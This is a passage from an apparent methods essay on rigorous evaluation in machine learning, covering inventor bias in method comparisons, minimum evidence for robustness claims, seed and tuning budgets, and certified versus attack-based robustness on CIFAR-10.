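*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* measured the bias towards new methods using pairs of an older and a newer method. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in papers that introduced it, but only 64.3% of 77 comparisons in later papers by researchers with no stake in the pair. The first rate comes from a small sample, but the lower end of its 95% interval, about 75%, is still above 64.3%. The newer methods were better on average, since they won more than half of the neutral comparisons, but their inventors greatly overstated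 how reliably they won.

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* notes that researchers may search for a dataset on which their method wins, choose conditions that suit it, or adjust it to the datasets they use during development. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* adds that inventors spend months learning how to tune their own method and rarely learn as much about the baseline. These biases favor the researchers' own method in every paper, so they do not cancel out as more papers are published.

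### A minimum for five kinds of claim

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three types of statement that a test result might support. "The network withstood the attack on 5,200 of these 10,000 images" only describes what happened. "It would withstand the attack on about 52% of similar images" is an inference, which needs a confidence interval. "It is more secure" is an evaluation, which also requires that the test measure what people mean by security. The table lists the proposed minimum evidence for five common claims in robust training.

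| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This network has 52% measured robust accuracy | An unmodified standard attack suite, a confidence interval and public weights, plus an adaptive attack if the defence changes more than the training loss | How a retrained network would perform |
| Recipe A gives more robust networks than recipe B | Equal tuning, the same checkpoint rule, stated budgets and at least five new seeds each, with more for gaps below about 0.6 points | Which ingredient is responsible |
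| This component causes the gain | An ablation with the same settings and number of seeds, plus a control that matches any added data or compute | Whether it helps in other recipes |
| The gain holds across datasets and models | The same comparison on at least six combinations chosen in advance | Datasets and models unlike those tested |
| No attack in the threat model succeeds | A proof for each input counted as secure | Attacks outside the threat model |

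A component claim may need more than a simple ablation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model on the quarter of their examples with the best-structured reasoning, and it scored 69.5%, the same as with all the examples. A random quarter scored 69.0%, a difference well within the noise, so the selection rule had no detectable effect. Without this control, the first result would have suggested that careful selection could make up for a smaller training set. The CAPO run without its attack was a similar control.

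For a claim across datasets, each dataset counts once, however many seeds it has. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) follows this rule by averaging over seeds within each task, then over tasks within each dataset, then over datasets. The minimum of six datasets comes from a sign test. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win all six independent comparisons only about 3% of the time. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are similar enough that they probably count as less than two independent datasets.

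### Comparing two recipes in 22 runs

A laboratory can test a claim about two recipes with fairly few training runs by tuning on one seed. It tries six settings of each method, which takes 12 runs, and uses validation images to pick the best setting for each. It then trains each method at its chosen setting with five new seeds, which takes another 10 runs.

| Design | Tuning runs | Final runs | Total |
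|---|---|---|---|
| Six settings on one seed | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Six settings on three seeds | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Full grid, six settings on five seeds | 60 | none | 60 |

At Pan and Yao's figure of about two hours per run, the smallest design takes 44 hours and the full grid takes 120. Both methods get six trials, even if one has more settings to tune. For example, one method might use six values of weight decay, and the other three values of weight decay with each of two values of $\beta$. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, the laboratory should widen the range for both methods.

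The final evaluation has to use seeds that were not used for tuning. Otherwise the reported average would include the lucky run that led to the settings being chosen. Eimer and colleagues recommend this separation because settings can overfit the tuning seeds.

Tuning with one seed per setting mainly makes the choice of settings less reliable. Suppose that the two best settings of a method differ by 0.5 points and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3. Tuning with one seed would choose the worse setting 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% for five seeds. If the settings differ by only 0.2 points, the error rate with one seed rises to 32%. The average loss with one seed is about 0.06 points in either case, because a smaller difference makes mistakes more likely but reduces the loss from each one.

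Unstable training makes mistakes more serious. If one run in three collapses, as may have happened in the Greek experiment, the search has a one in three chance of rejecting the best setting because of a bad seed. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) warns that settings tuned on one fixed seed can perform poorly on others. In its tests, the best approach was to run the most promising settings on more seeds. In the 22-run design, a laboratory could rerun the top two settings of each method on one more seed, bringing the total to 26 runs.

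The final error bars also leave out the uncertainty in the hyperparameter search. Five runs at a poor setting can give similar scores, which makes the result look more certain than it is. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the performance lost by choosing settings on a few seeds, and found that this loss approached zero only as the number of seeds grew.

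The full grid can account for this uncertainty. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests drawing random samples from the runs at each setting, picking the best setting, and repeating this many times to see how much the result varies. The full grid also shows how sensitive each method is to its settings, whereas the design that uses less compute has only one noisy result per setting.

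However, the full grid introduces its own bias if a paper uses the same scores to select a setting and to report its performance. With six equally good settings and five seeds each, the best average would be about 0.17 points too high.

With five final seeds per method and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, either design can reliably detect a gap of about 0.6 points. A laboratory that expects a smaller gain should add final seeds before tuning trials, unless the search results suggest the settings are still far from their best.

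### Security against every allowed attack

A claim that no attack in the threat model can succeed differs from other claims because one successful attack refutes it, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and under the 8/255 limit an attacker can set most of them to any of 17 levels. This gives up to about $10^{3780}$ altered versions of each image, of which an attack tests only a tiny fraction.

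A proof covers every allowed input at once. Mao and colleagues illustrate the simplest method, IBP, with a network that computes $2 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum must lie between −2 and 2, so the maximum lies between 0 and 2. The output therefore also lies between 0 and 2 and cannot be negative. A verifier does the same for an image classifier by showing that no wrong class can score higher than the right one.

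Such proofs currently involve a large tradeoff. The table shows results from Mao and colleagues for one small network on CIFAR-10, with the 8/255 limit.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| EDAC, a newer kind of adversarial training | 78.95% | about 0% | 42.48% |
| MTL-IBP, certified training | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

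True robust accuracy on these test images lies between the last two columns. It is known to within 0.6 points for MTL-IBP but could be anywhere up to 42.48% for EDAC. The zeros mean that the verifier could not finish a proof within 1,000 seconds for any of the first ten images. They do not mean that the network is easy to break. The certified network's clean accuracy is about 25 points lower than EDAC's. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, this loss almost disappears, and the best method has 98.52% proved robust accuracy.

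Verification also becomes much harder as networks grow, so the large networks at the top of the leaderboards have no such proofs. The best available substitute is sustained adaptive attack, which requires public weights and code, outsiders who try to break the defence, and varied attacks. Variety matters because five variants of PGD may all fail for the same reason. Tests by a defence's own inventors are not enough, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had passed such tests. By contrast, later attacks only slightly lowered the robust accuracy of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained.

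Proving robustness to jailbreaks would first require an exact definition of a harmful reply, and Beyer and colleagues argue that no universally valid one exists. Testing can support only the narrower claim that particular attacks with a stated budget had not raised the success rate above a certain level by a certain date.
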